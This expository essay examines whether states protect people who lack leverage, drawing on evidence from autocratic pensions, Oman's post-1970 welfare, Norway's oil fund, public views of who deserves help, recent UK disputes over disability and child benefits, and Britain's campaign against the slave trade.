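Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2003), in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, found that dictators do not spend much less on pensions than elected governments do, which suggests that votes are not the main protection for old people. They gave 142 countries a democracy score for the years 1960–90, from 0 (complete autocracy) to 1 (complete democracy), and used regressions to compare countries with similar incomes, population sizes and shares of old people, while allowing for communism and British legal traditions.

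Usable pension data covered 110 countries. A full democracy spent 0.08 per cent of GDP less on pensions than a similar autocracy, which is practically nothing. The differences in spending on education and other social benefits were also small enough to be due to chance. The age of the population mattered much more. For each extra percentage point of people over 65, a country spent another 0.58 per cent of GDP on pensions.

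The same economists found that pension policy in Spain and Portugal did not change noticeably when their dictatorships ended in the 1970s. *Social Security and Democracy* reports that democracies, if anything, spend slightly less on social security than similar autocracies. But autocracies were more likely to torture, execute and censor people, and they spent more on their armies, by about 3.4 per cent of GDP.

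These results are imprecise. Given the margin of error, democracies might have spent anything from about 1 per cent of GDP less on pensions to 0.8 per cent more. Either would be a large change for a poor country that spends 2 per cent of GDP on pensions. The comparison may also miss some of democracy's effects. If democracy helps people live longer, as the studies of women's suffrage and Brazilian voting machines suggest, it also creates more pensioners. Mulligan and colleagues leave that effect out by comparing only countries with equally old populations.

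These studies measured how much governments spent on pensions, and only partly who received them. A government spending 3 per cent of GDP could pay a little to every old farmer or a lot to retired colonels. Pension spending is also not a good measure of how a government treats people in general. Mulligan and colleagues counted Oman as spending nothing on pensions, but its government was building clinics and schools for much of the period they studied.

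Their explanation is that a dictator also needs popular support, and that groups can press their interests on him without voting. That would still be leverage, but it would help only the people whose support he needs. Knutsen and Rasmussen (2018), in *The Autocratic Welfare State*, found evidence of this in data on 140 countries going back to the 1880s. Autocracies were no less likely than democracies to have old-age pensions, but their pensions covered fewer people. The pensions also seemed to help regimes survive.

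A dictator who wants an army officer to stay loyal for the next 30 years has reason to offer a pension rather than cash. He can pay a bonus today, but the officer knows that the payments may stop as soon as the dictator feels safe. A pension law is harder to abandon, because an office keeps records and thousands of other officers expect the same payment. The pension also gives the officer a stake in the regime's survival, since a successor might not honour the law. When Bismarck introduced the first national pension, he similarly thought that German workers who expected a pension would be easier to govern.

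Grünewald (2022), in *Power consolidation with welfare designs?*, found that autocracies introducing their first pensions were more likely to choose social insurance, which ties benefits to particular jobs and contributions. This lets a ruler direct money to the groups he needs and leave out peasants and people who have never had a formal job. But democracies also use social insurance, so the design alone doesn't reveal a ruler's motives. Review of Democracy's *Authoritarian Welfare States* (2026) also criticises studies that stretch the argument by treating even cheap credit before Turkey's 2023 election as social policy. If welfare includes every favour to a possible supporter, the conclusion that autocrats use welfare to win support is built into the definition.

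### China's two kinds of pension

China has one pension scheme for employees, mostly in cities, and another for residents without such jobs, most of them in the countryside. Based on official figures for 2023, the employees' scheme paid about 140 million people an average of about 3,700 yuan (roughly $520) a month, while the residents' scheme paid about 170 million people an average of roughly 220 yuan ($31). Beijing sets a minimum for the residents' scheme, which was 143 yuan a month in 2025, and local governments can add to it.

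None of these pensioners can vote the government out, but the urban ones can cause it more trouble. In the late 1990s, many state-owned firms closed or stopped paying pensions. Retired workers, who often lived close together in housing built by their old employer, blocked roads and railways in protest. The central government ordered that pensions be paid on time and in full, and gave provinces money to do it. Old farmers outnumber urban pensioners, but their numbers give them little leverage because they live far apart and far from government offices, and cannot organise.

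Urban workers and their employers paid more into the pension system, which explains much of the gap between a retired factory worker's pension and a retired farmer's. It does not explain why civil servants had the most generous pensions in the country, since they generally paid no contributions until a reform in the mid-2010s. Farmers had contributed in other ways. For decades they had to sell grain to the state at low prices, and they paid a special tax on agriculture until 2006. The government seems to have rewarded people according to how much it needed their loyalty, though officials may also have believed that land and children would support farmers in old age.

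Leverage is a weaker explanation for why old farmers get pensions at all. In 2009 China began a rural pension that paid at least 55 yuan a month, even to people over 60 who had never contributed. Most of them had little power to help or hurt the government. But villages had seen many protests over land and taxes, and the government wanted people to spend more during the financial crisis. The pensions also gave the government leverage over families, because old people could claim without contributing only if their adult children joined the scheme and began to pay in.

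### Oman and the threat of revolution

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly over $8,000 per head a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, yet child deaths fell much further in Oman between 1971 and 2010. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) try to explain why some oil states look after their people.

One argument starts from the selfish ruler of selectorate theory, who would normally keep the oil money for himself and a few allies. When an organised movement with mass support threatens to take over the national government, he spends some of the money on schools and clinics, which may win over the movement's potential supporters. Oil lets him pay for soldiers as well, whereas a poorer ruler would have to choose.

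British diplomatic records show that Sultan Said of Oman shared little of the oil money that began to arrive in the 1960s. In 1968 his budget gave 75 per cent to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He thought schools would encourage rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." By then, a left-wing revolt that had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965 aimed to overthrow monarchies across the Gulf. Another group began organising in the rest of Oman and attacked the army there in 1970. That July, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British help.

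Within days, Qaboos ordered new schools, clinics and water supplies. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and schools increased from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. He also kept paying for the war against the rebels, who had lost by 1976. Defence still took 45 per cent of a much larger budget in 1975.

Eibl and Hertog then tested whether the same thing happened elsewhere. They used experts' ratings of how seriously movements outside normal politics had threatened each government. For every threatened country, they estimated how health and schooling would have developed without the threat, based on unthreatened countries with similar earlier trends. The results over the next 15 years were roughly as follows:

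| Aim of the movement | Oil-rich countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| To take over the national government | Health care and schooling became more equal, and secondary enrolment was 15 percentage points higher | No consistent effect |
| To break away from the country | No consistent effect | Mostly worse |

The difference between the two kinds of movement supports this explanation, since better hospitals are unlikely to satisfy people who want their own state. The effect also seemed limited to left-wing movements, which usually demand a fairer share of the money, though there were few other movements to study.

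People who could never have joined a revolt benefited too. A clinic that Qaboos built to keep young men from joining the rebels also treated the men's grandmothers and disabled sisters, as selectorate theory predicts for public goods.

### Religion, legitimacy and the sultan's own aims

Religion can't explain why the spending in Oman began in 1970, because Said and Qaboos belonged to the same branch of Islam and ruled the same people. Islam teaches that the rich should help the poor, which may have made it easier for Qaboos to justify his spending.

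Legitimacy is harder to rule out. Qaboos had just overthrown his father with the help of a foreign power, so he needed to justify his rule. In his first statement he deplored his father's failure to use the country's new wealth for its people. If Omanis had thought he had no right to rule, more of them might have joined the rebels, so the need for legitimacy and the fear of revolt gave him much the same reason to build clinics.

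The rulers' own aims clearly mattered. Said faced the revolt for five years and responded mainly with soldiers. Qaboos had complained in private as early as 1966 that his father was cut off from the people and ignored their demands. British officials recorded that Qaboos kept asking for development projects, and also that he saw development as necessary for stability. The threat of revolution may have worked partly by changing who was in power, since without it the British and some of the Omani elite might have tolerated a miserly sultan for much longer. Leverage can therefore help bring a more generous ruler to power, as well as frighten a selfish one into spending more on the people.

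Diplomats working to prevent a revolution may have been too quick to interpret new schools as attempts to prevent one. But Eibl and Hertog found that rulers of other Gulf monarchies also expanded welfare after unrest, including where there was no palace coup or colonial power. In Saudi Arabia, for example, Crown Prince Faisal promised welfare and political reform in 1962 but delivered only the welfare.

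### Problems with comparing countries

The contrast with Equatorial Guinea is somewhat unfair, because the country began producing large amounts of oil only in the mid-1990s, about 30 years after Oman. For most of the period from 1971 to 2010 it was poor, and until 1979 it had a dictator who drove a large part of the population into exile. Still, its oil wealth did children little good. In 2010 its child death rate was above the average of 89 for sub-Saharan Africa, where most countries had far less money. Its president has faced plots, including an attempted coup by foreign mercenaries in 2004, but he could counter that kind of threat without providing better health care.

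Few oil-rich countries have faced a serious revolutionary movement, and many of those that have are Arab monarchies that watched one another closely. Eibl and Hertog got similar results when they left out the Middle East and North Africa, but with even fewer cases. When they replaced oil income with income from other minerals or foreign aid, the pattern disappeared. Those incomes were much smaller, so this may not mean much, but applying the theory to other kinds of unearned government income is risky.

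Bad services can also cause threats, as in Oman, where people rebelled partly because they had so few schools and clinics. Eibl and Hertog reply that threatened and unthreatened countries had followed similar trends beforehand, and that worsening services before a revolt should make a later improvement harder to find. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't account for revolts that never happened. A ruler who built hospitals early, out of fear or kindness, may have prevented any movement from forming, and would then count as unthreatened. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the finding that pensions help autocracies survive, because secure regimes may find it easier to start pension schemes.

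The experts rated most of these threats long after the events. An expert who knows that a sultan suddenly built 65 schools may conclude that he was very afraid of the rebels. Evidence of what rulers believed at the time would be better, and Eibl and Hertog used it for Oman, but few governments have left such frank records.

### When the threat has gone

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine object that a regime that buys off its people can always go back to repression. Oman hasn't done so. Its revolutionary left had practically disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government kept providing health care and schools. Since 2024, citizens over 60 have also been entitled to a pension of 115 rials a month (about $300), even if they never had a job.

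Oman is some of the better evidence that good treatment can outlast the leverage that produced it. But Omanis kept some leverage after the rebels lost. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, thousands of Omanis joined in, and Qaboos promised 50,000 jobs and a monthly payment for people looking for work. Taking away benefits that people have had for decades can also easily provoke a revolt.

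Oman's new pension is for citizens only. Foreigners make up over two-fifths of the population and do most of the work in private firms. The economy could hardly run without them, but employers can easily replace any one of them, and the government can send troublemakers home. An Omani who has never worked is entitled to the pension, while a Bangladeshi builder who has worked in the country for 30 years is not. If institutions served people mainly for their work, the builder would get the pension instead. Omanis may get more because they could revolt together, or because their rulers think a state owes more to its own people.

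Norway set up its welfare state before it had oil. Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022), in *Reforming to Survive*, argue that fear of revolution prompted some of its early social policy. After the Russian Revolution, Norwegian leaders made concessions to workers who they thought might also revolt. Across countries, governments that faced greater revolutionary threats expanded social policy more, and some of the differences lasted for decades. By 1967, two years before its first major oil field was discovered, Norway had a national insurance system that included old-age pensions.

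Norway's generosity did not begin as pure benevolence, and its government still needs people's taxes and votes. Its treatment of today's pensioners is therefore weak evidence of what a state would do if it needed nobody.

Norway's treatment of its future citizens is more informative. The country has saved much of its oil income in a fund that Drago and Laine valued at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Voters could elect a party that promised to spend it all on them, but governments have mostly kept to a guideline of spending about 3 per cent of the fund a year. This should leave most of it for people who are too young to vote or not yet born. Norwegians also have a selfish reason for restraint, since spending the money quickly would push up prices and hurt other industries. But selfish voters would still want to use up the fund within their lifetimes, and Norwegians have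 shown little sign of wanting this.

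## Disability support and public views of who deserves help

Norwegian voters seem willing to leave money to people who haven't been born yet, but voters are not equally generous to everyone. Their generosity depends largely on deservingness, the public's judgement of whether a group merits help. If people judge mainly by past or future contributions, deservingness is close to the dependence thesis, but it may protect people who can never contribute if other criteria also count.

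### How people judge who deserves help

The Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot summarized earlier research, most of it American, and concluded that people use five criteria to decide who deserves help. The last column below shows how an adult severely disabled since birth might do on each.

| Criterion | People seem to deserve more if | An adult severely disabled from birth |
|---|---|---|
| Control | They could not have prevented their need | Plainly could not have prevented it |
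| Attitude | They are grateful and cooperative | Varies |
| Reciprocity | They have contributed, or will | Has usually paid in nothing and may never be able to |
| Identity | They resemble the people judging them | Often a compatriot, but may seem very different |
| Need | They can't manage without help | Needs a great deal |

Van Oorschot (2006) compared how concerned Europeans were about four groups, using a survey from 1999 and 2000 that covered 23 countries. People were most concerned about the elderly, closely followed by sick and disabled people. They were less concerned about the unemployed, and least concerned about immigrants. The order was much the same across countries and social groups.

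Europeans clearly did not rank these groups by how useful they would be. Most unemployed people will work again and many immigrants already do, while most pensioners never will. Power doesn't explain the order very well either, because sick and disabled people have much less of it than pensioners. But respondents could say they were concerned without giving anything up. The survey also used one category for a builder with a ruined back and someone who has never been able to work, so it can't show whether people feel differently about the two.

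Americans are reputed to dislike welfare and Scandinavians to like it. In *Crowding Out Culture* (2014), the Danish political scientists Aarøe and Petersen tested whether they disagree about who deserves help. They asked about a thousand people each in the United States and Denmark to imagine a man on welfare. A random third learned nothing else about him. Another third read that he had always had a regular job, had been injured at work and was very keen to get back. The rest read that he was fit and healthy but had never had a regular job and didn't want one. Everyone then said whether the rules for getting welfare should be stricter for people like him.

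With no other information about a welfare recipient, Danes were more generous than Americans. With either of the longer descriptions, the difference between the countries nearly disappeared. Danes and Americans were both much harsher towards the man who didn't want a job than towards the injured worker. Kling, in *Explaining Preferences for Redistribution*, takes this to mean that Americans have no special cultural aversion to redistribution. Aarøe and Petersen think the two publics apply the same rule but imagine different people. When asked what came to mind about welfare recipients, Americans were more likely to mention laziness, and Danes bad luck.

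This is good evidence that the rule is widely shared, at least in two rich countries, but it is less clear what the rule is. The injured man was not to blame for his situation, and he had also worked all his life and wanted to work again, so he met the criteria of both control and reciprocity. People may have wanted to help him because he was unlucky or because he was a worker. Asking about a man who had been unable to work since birth would have separated these explanations.

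The result also shows how easily opinion can change. In 2011 a Danish politician held up a single mother, whom the press called Carina, as an example of poverty, and the public argued for weeks about whether she was really poor. A year later, a man later known as Lazy Robert said on television that he would rather live on benefits than take a bad job. Aarøe told Aarhus University that politicians can change attitudes considerably by calling people lazy or unlucky. Petersen, Slothuus and colleagues similarly found, in *Deservingness versus values in public opinion on welfare*, that such cues prompt people to judge a recipient almost automatically. People who cannot speak for themselves therefore depend on others to describe them favorably.

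### Whether people have to contribute to deserve help

Reciprocity matters a good deal. Reeskens and van der Meer (2019) described imaginary unemployed people to 23,000 Dutch respondents and asked how much benefit each should get. Whether the person was trying to get back to work mattered most, followed by whether he was to blame for losing his job, and then whether he was of foreign origin. Respondents gave less to immigrants who did everything right than to natives who did the same. The preference for people who look for work could reflect expected contribution, but the penalty for immigrants can't, since an immigrant who finds a job pays the same taxes. Politicians' feelings of kinship had a similar effect in Broockman's experiment with emails to legislators.

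People may also admit to fewer prejudices in company. For *Why deservingness theory needs qualitative research*, Laenen, Rossetti and van Oorschot listened to group discussions in three countries with different kinds of welfare state. The participants talked about control, reciprocity and need, but not about attitude or identity. They also repeated, to some extent, the principles of their own country's system, so some of these norms may be a result of the welfare state as well as a cause of it.

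A purely selfish government could gain from investing in people's future work, but it would have no reason to reward work they did thirty years ago, except that, as with pensions, breaking promises to old workers would alarm young ones. People who want to reward past work are mostly following a norm about fairness. If machines replaced most workers, that norm might protect the replaced workers but not their grandchildren, who may never have had jobs.

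LSE's *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare* (2014) attributes their shared rule, that the unlucky deserve help and the lazy don't, to social instincts. In one version of this idea, our ancestors gained by feeding a hunter with a broken leg, who would recover and share his next kill, and lost by feeding a healthy man who never hunted. If that is right, concern for the unlucky began partly as an investment. But Danes who feel sorry for an injured stranger don't expect him to repay them, and the feeling seems to extend to people who will never recover.

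Public sympathy for disabled people doesn't depend on their leverage. As in Schneider and Ingram's theory, though, this sympathy influences the government mostly through other people's votes.

### Disability benefits as insurance

Self-interested voters have reason to support disability benefits too. In *Beyond Health*, Deshpande and Lockwood (2021) calculated what the two main American disability programmes are worth as insurance. Together the programmes pay nearly 13 million people $200 billion a year in cash, or roughly $15,000 each.

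About half of the programmes' insurance value comes from risks other than bad health. Deshpande and Lockwood compared recipients with more and less severe health conditions. Before they began to get benefits, those with less severe conditions were 40 per cent more likely to have lost a job in a mass layoff, 23 per cent more likely to have been evicted and 19 per cent more likely to have lost a home to foreclosure. A man with a bad back, for example, may manage until his factory closes and then find that nobody else will hire him.

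Deshpande and Lockwood estimated the value of disability benefits by comparing them with a tax cut that would cost the government the same. Money is worth more to people who have little of it, and recipients with less severe conditions were living on about $17,000 a year before they got benefits. But benefits also discourage some people from working. After allowing for both effects, $1,000 of disability benefits was worth about as much as $1,640 of tax cuts. Compared with the equivalent tax cut, benefits were worth $9,900 more per recipient each year for people with more severe conditions and $7,700 more for people with less severe conditions.

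These figures depend on the rest of the American system. If unemployment insurance were better, disability benefits would cover fewer other risks. The figures also depend on the fact that people who could earn a decent wage mostly don't apply. Even someone who morally disapproved of giving benefits to people with less severe conditions, and so valued each dollar they received a third less, would still prefer those benefits to the tax cut.

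American debate about disability benefits has centred on the worry that people who aren't very ill are getting them. If voters supported the programmes purely as insurance, they should be glad that the programmes also cover a layoff in middle age. But many seem to care whether the recipient could have avoided needing help. Perhaps they don't know how often bad health and bad luck at work occur together, or can't imagine it happening to them. In either case, self-interest explains less of their opinions than we would expect.

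### People who never paid in

Reciprocity is no better than insurance at explaining help for people disabled from birth, unless a parent's contributions count for them.

Disability benefits reflect the American split between social insurance and assistance for the poor. A disabled worker who has paid enough Social Security tax gets a monthly benefit based on past earnings. The average benefit was about $1,630 in early 2026. Someone who has never worked may qualify only for Supplemental Security Income, which pays at most $994 a month from the federal government. To get it, a single person must have no more than $2,000 in savings, a limit Congress has not raised since 1989.

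As an exception for families, an adult who became disabled before the age of 22 can claim on a parent's work record once that parent retires, becomes disabled or dies. The payment can be up to half of the parent's full benefit, or up to three-quarters after the parent's death. The parent's past work helps the disabled person even after the parent has died and can no longer vote.

Britain makes less of a distinction. Its main disability benefit for adults in England and Wales is the Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of being disabled. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026) notes that people can get it in or out of work. They don't need to have paid any contributions. PIP pays up to £194.60 a week, and a woman who has never been able to hold a job gets as much as an engineer who was injured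 last year and has the same needs. The dependence thesis can explain this only through the leverage of people who care about her.

Britain has also become less generous to the same people. Until 2012 it let people who became disabled in childhood or youth claim an out-of-work benefit as if they had paid contributions. The coalition government ended this for new claimants, arguing that they should be on the same footing as everybody else. The House of Lords voted to keep the rule, but the House of Commons overturned that vote. Ministers said most of those affected would get means-tested support instead.

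In April 2026 the government roughly halved the extra Universal Credit for new claimants who are too ill or disabled to work, to £217 a month, but kept the higher rate for people near the end of life and people with severe lifelong conditions. A government that cared only about returns might have cut benefits to push people into jobs, but it would have had no reason to spare those who could never work. The exemption is much better explained by how little control these people have over their condition and how much they need help. It also costs little, because few people qualify. Charities complained that it left out people whose severe conditions come and go.

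Being blameless and helpless does not reliably protect people, as the Nazi killing of disabled patients shows. In modern Britain, the strength of norms about who deserves help becomes clearer when the government is short of money. Between 2024 and 2026, Labour governments had to decide how far to support pensioners, disabled people and children in larger families. In May 2025, when ministers were under pressure over all three groups, Curtice (2025), in *What should the Government prioritise when tackling its welfare trilemma*, estimated that giving way on all of them would cost nearly £10 billion a year. She also observed that the pressure was greatest where each person had the least at stake.

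### Winter fuel payments

In July 2024 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced that only pensioners on means-tested benefits would keep their winter fuel payments, which are worth £200 or £300 a year to most households. About 10 million pensioners lost the payments, and the Treasury expected to save around £1.4 billion in the first year. The government argued that most pensioners didn't need the money. Charities replied that many poor pensioners would lose it because they had never claimed the benefits that would have qualified them.

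Public opinion on means-testing winter fuel payments varied with the wording of the question. Morning Star's *Change course on winter fuel payments, government told* reported a YouGov poll in which 59 per cent opposed Reeves's decision and 28 per cent supported it. When YouGov (2024) asked that September about means-testing the payments without mentioning Reeves, opinion was about evenly split. People agreed more about pensioners with an obvious claim to help. In research for Age UK's *Three in four pensioners admitted they were cold in their own homes*, 85 per cent said that disabled pensioners should get the payment.

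The government kept its means test for winter fuel payments through the winter and backed down only after Labour did very badly in the local elections of May 2025. Morning Star's *A third of people back scrapping winter fuel payment means-test* says the issue was central to those elections. By then, only 7 per cent of people wanted to keep the policy as it was, according to Diss Express' *One third of people back restoring winter fuel payments to all pensioners*. A third wanted to restore the payments to all pensioners, while 44 per cent wanted to keep a means test but include more pensioners.

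In June, Reeves restored the payments to pensioners with incomes of up to £35,000, about 9 million people, at a cost of about £1.25 billion. Maddox (2025), in *Labour's fear of Reform sparked Reeves's reversal*, reported that a poll just beforehand had put Nigel Farage's party, Reform UK, on 36 per cent among pensioners and Labour on 16. Under the new rule, which still applies, the government pays all pensioners first and then takes the money back through the tax system from those above the threshold, as a minister explained in UK Parliament's *Winter Fuel Payment* (2026).

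Pensioners' own votes explain this reversal best. Many people had disliked the cut from the start, and ministers already knew that some poor pensioners would suffer, but Labour didn't change course until it had lost elections. Need can't be the main reason either. Curtice points out that pensioners are half as likely as children to be poor, and that a couple of decades of rising pensions had made the payments much less necessary than when Labour introduced them in 1997. Sympathy for the old probably made the cut harder to defend, but the final threshold also gave money to many people who were comfortably off.

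### The revolt over disability benefits

In March 2025 the government announced a plan to save about £5 billion a year by making PIP harder to get and reducing the health-related part of Universal Credit. Around 3 million people stood to lose income. According to Curtice, who runs the Resolution Foundation think tank, those who failed the stricter test for PIP would lose an average of £4,500 a year, and a typical recipient would lose a fifth of their income. The government's own figures showed that the plan would push 250,000 more people into poverty. The Resolution Foundation thought up to 105,000 might find work, which would make up for little of the loss.

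The government found these cuts harder to push through than Curtice had expected. He thought they would meet less resistance than the winter fuel decision because they would hurt fewer people, and a simple count of votes would lead to the same prediction. Self (2026), in *How Keir Starmer’s 2025 welfare rebels responded to the Milburn review*, counts 128 Labour MPs who signed an amendment to stop the bill, voted against it, or did both.

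The prime minister, Keir Starmer, had a majority of about 165, so he would have lost if roughly 83 of his own MPs had voted with the opposition. He first offered to protect people who already received PIP. This would have limited the losses to people who were not yet disabled or had not yet claimed, few of whom would have known that the cuts would affect them. The rebels wanted more, and on 1 July, 90 minutes before the vote, the government postponed the PIP changes until after a review. Even then, 49 Labour MPs voted against the bill. It passed, and its remaining provisions included the lower rate of Universal Credit for new claimants.

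This is a clear case of indirect leverage, because a defender of the dependence thesis can say exactly who pressed the government and what it stood to lose. It is harder to explain why the MPs used their leverage. Some must have worried about their seats, since every constituency has thousands of people on disability benefits, with relatives who vote. But rebelling was also risky. A year earlier, Starmer had suspended seven Labour MPs for voting against him over child benefits, and he later suspended four of the welfare rebels for several months. Vicky Foxcroft had resigned as a government whip over the bill.

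Marie Tidball, an MP born with a disability affecting all four of her limbs, spoke and voted against the bill. She had more reason than most to care, as did the American senators with disabled relatives who promoted the Americans with Disabilities Act. But far too few MPs had such a personal connection to defeat a government by themselves. The norms of many other MPs, backed by their power over the prime minister, seem to explain the revolt best.

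That protection has since weakened. Starmer resigned in 2026, and Andy Burnham replaced him with the help of several rebels. Self found that two signatories of the amendment were in the cabinet, five held other ministerial posts and one was a whip. A further 13 rebels, including Tidball, were unpaid aides to ministers. All of them are expected to vote with the government or resign. Having allies in office may help disabled people when ministers write policy, but it makes a revolt harder to organise.

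In November 2026 the former health secretary Alan Milburn published a review of why so many young people are out of work. Disability News Service's *Most Labour MPs appear to accept Milburn’s arguments for huge cuts* (2026) reports that most Labour backbenchers seemed to accept his case for cutting young disabled people's benefits to pay for more help with finding jobs. *Left wing Labour MPs are gearing up to oppose disability benefit overhaul* (Jarvis, 2026) reported that several MPs had criticised the idea before the final report came out, and in early December a disabled people's organisation told a committee of MPs that it was appalled.

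Milburn's proposal may have met less resistance than the 2025 cuts because young people are expected to contribute later. They could have forty years of work ahead of them, so ministers can present less cash and more job support as an investment. That argument doesn't apply to a young man who will never be able to work. If the government adopts the proposal, the exemptions will show whether it is still willing to pay for people who offer no return.

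The review that followed the revolt also reported in November. The disability minister, Stephen Timms, led it with disabled people. It recommended replacing PIP with a reformed cash benefit and a better assessment. The government immediately accepted two proposals: a faster route for people with severe conditions and fewer repeat assessments for people unlikely to improve. Gopal (2026) notes in *The future of Personal Independence Payments* that the review was not asked to consider how much PIP costs. Disability News Service fears, in *Timms Review opens door to government cuts* (2026), that ministers will use the redesign to save money. Ministers plan to publish detailed proposals early in 2027, so the cuts that MPs stopped in 2025 may return in another form.

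### The end of the two-child limit

The two-child limit denied families extra means-tested support for third and later children born after 5 April 2017. Mahmood (2026), in *New stats show 300,000 children have been lifted from poverty*, puts the loss at between £2,780 and £3,455 a year for each affected child. Reeves announced in November 2025 that she would abolish the limit, and it ended on 6 April 2026. The Independent's *50,000 families to gain nothing after two child benefit cap* cites an official forecast that 560,000 families would gain an average of £5,310 a year. The families in its title gain nothing because a separate cap limits a household's total benefits.

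Abolition will cost about £3 billion a year by 2029–30, according to Save the Children. The government expects it to take 450,000 children out of poverty by then. *Poverty*, a page by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, puts the immediate effect at 350,000.

Two weeks before Reeves's announcement, YouGov (2025) found that voters favoured keeping the two-child limit over abolishing it by 57 per cent to 28. The figures had hardly changed since July 2024, when YouGov's *Six in ten Britons support the cap being kept* also found Labour voters in favour of the limit by 50 per cent to 38. More parents backed the limit than opposed it, by 43 per cent to 28, in a poll reported by London Loves Business' *Over two in five UK voters support the two child benefit cap*. So voting by relatives doesn't explain very well why the limit ended, although parents who were losing thousands of pounds a year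 presumably felt differently from parents of one child.

People who supported the limit often thought that parents shouldn't have more children than they could afford, which is a judgement about control. Ministers answered by talking about the children, who had not chosen the size of their families. In the government's press release *Two-child limit scrapped* (2026), the employment minister says the limit held children back "through no fault of their own". This change of emphasis can affect public opinion. When the campaign group 38 Degrees commissioned a poll that presented abolition as a way to reduce child poverty, 34 per cent wanted to keep the limit and 33 per cent to scrap it.

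Cost also mattered to people. In the poll that London Loves Business reported, 30 per cent thought the limit was right whatever the country could afford, 22 per cent thought it was morally wrong but too expensive to abolish, and 17 per cent thought it was wrong and affordable to abolish. More people thought the limit was wrong than right, but over half of those who thought it wrong would have kept it to save money. This suggests that a norm may have limited effect when following it costs billions.

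The government also argued that abolishing the limit was an investment. According to its press release, children who grow up poor earn around half as much by the age of 40 as better-off children. But the return would come decades later, and the limit may have encouraged some people to work. IFS's *Should the government scrap the two-child limit* (2025) cites a study which found that the limit raised employment among affected mothers by 3 percentage points. Reeves also had to find the money immediately. Vaz (2026), in *Universal Credit (Removal of Two Child Limit) Bill*, says it came from reducing fraud and error, taxing online gambling and changing Motability, the scheme through which disabled people lease cars, so some disabled people may have helped to pay for the children's gains.

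Ideology fits this decision best. Charities and many Labour MPs had long believed that the limit was wrong, and they got what they wanted against majority opinion. Yet Labour had been in power for sixteen months when Reeves announced the decision, and in July 2024 Starmer had suspended seven of his MPs for voting to end the limit. Public opinion and Labour's basic beliefs changed little between the suspensions and the announcement, but the revolt over disability benefits had shown Starmer how much he needed his MPs. Poor children still had no leverage, but a small group who cared strongly about them had gained some over a weak prime minister.

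Some Labour strategists also hoped for votes. Tryl (2025) argued in *Britons and the two-child limit* that abolition could help the party win support among people struggling with the cost of living. But if ministers had mainly wanted popularity, they could have spent £3 billion on something most voters already wanted.

The Conservatives, who introduced the limit, have said they would bring it back. If they win the next election and do so, children in large families will have lost support, regained it and lost it again depending on which party held power, with no change in how useful they are or in who can vote on their behalf.

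## Historical cases of protecting and abandoning powerless minorities

Most of the people in these British disputes could vote or had parents who could, and they stood to lose a few thousand pounds a year. Other groups have had less power and more to lose: Africans on Atlantic slave ships, children living in the United States illegally, people with HIV in poor countries, and disabled patients in Nazi Germany. Some gained protection that lasted decades, while others lost it within days. To explain the difference, we need to know what others gave up to protect them, who pressed for that protection, and what power those advocates had.

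### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

In 1807 Parliament banned the British slave trade, and over the next sixty years British governments bribed, bullied and occasionally attacked other countries to make them stop too. Kaufmann and Pape (*Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, 1999) call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain 1.8 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease. By comparison, rich countries' foreign aid averaged 0.23 per cent of national income between 1975 and 1996, excluding aid that recipients had to spend on the donor's own goods.

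Very little of the 1.8 per cent was government spending. The navy, the diplomats and the courts took 0.05 per cent of national income, and compensation to slave owners took 0.09 per cent. Nearly all the rest was business that Britons gave up, such as selling slaves and supplying plantations, and the higher price of sugar. Some of the ships and money must have earned profits elsewhere, so the real loss may have been smaller. Still, people felt part of the cost directly. In 1833 Parliament agreed to pay slave owners £20 million, which meant a projected 4 per cent tax rise for ten years. From 1835 to 1846, duties that protected British colonies from cheaper slave-grown sugar cost consumers at least £5 million a year.

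Enslaved people had some leverage because they could revolt, as they did in Haiti in 1791 and Jamaica in 1831, but Africans whom traders had not yet captured had no leverage over Parliament. Most Britons had thought slavery wrong since at least the middle of the eighteenth century but had done nothing about it. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown calls this gap normal because people often live up to their values only selectively.

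The people who did act were mainly Protestant Dissenters, such as Baptists, Methodists and Quakers, who worshipped outside the Church of England and therefore had fewer legal rights. Many believed that God punishes sinful nations, and some took the loss of the American colonies as a warning. They also saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system. Planters harassed Dissenting missionaries and killed some, and the Church owned two slave plantations in Barbados.

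A Dissenter who wanted to save England from God's anger believed he was protecting his own country. Kaufmann and Pape doubt that any society would make such sacrifices purely for foreigners. They think expensive moral action abroad is most likely when it is part of an effort to reform the country at home. On this account, ideology explains the campaign better than altruism does, and Africans benefited because that ideology happened to include them.

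In 1807 the three largest Dissenting groups made up about 3.5 per cent of adults, and the great majority of men had no vote. But some 390,000 people had signed petitions against the slave trade in 1791–92, more than had elected Parliament. Conservatives resisting wider reforms could show some respect for public opinion by giving way on the slave trade, a concession that would change little at home. At this stage the campaigners' leverage came mainly from the rulers' need for legitimacy.

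The Reform Act of 1832 gave many Dissenters the vote. The elite may have passed it out of fear or, as Lizzeri and Persico argue, partly for its own benefit. Either way, Dissenters now made up about 21 per cent of the electorate. The main parties' vote shares were never more than 16 percentage points apart in the elections from 1835 to 1857, so Dissenters could decide who governed. Politicians also had little to offer them in exchange for dropping the issue of slavery. Kaufmann and Pape call the result a "saintly logroll", in which a party adopts a moral minority's cause because it needs the minority's support. In 1841 a Whig government fell after 33 of its own MPs deserted it because it proposed to stop favouring colonial sugar over slave-grown sugar.

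The dependence thesis is right about the British state here, since ministers served voters they needed. But those voters used their leverage to help strangers, and paid higher taxes and prices as a result. The Dissenters defended people without leverage for decades, whereas players with a veto in Güth and van Damme's experiment did not use it to defend a third player who had none.

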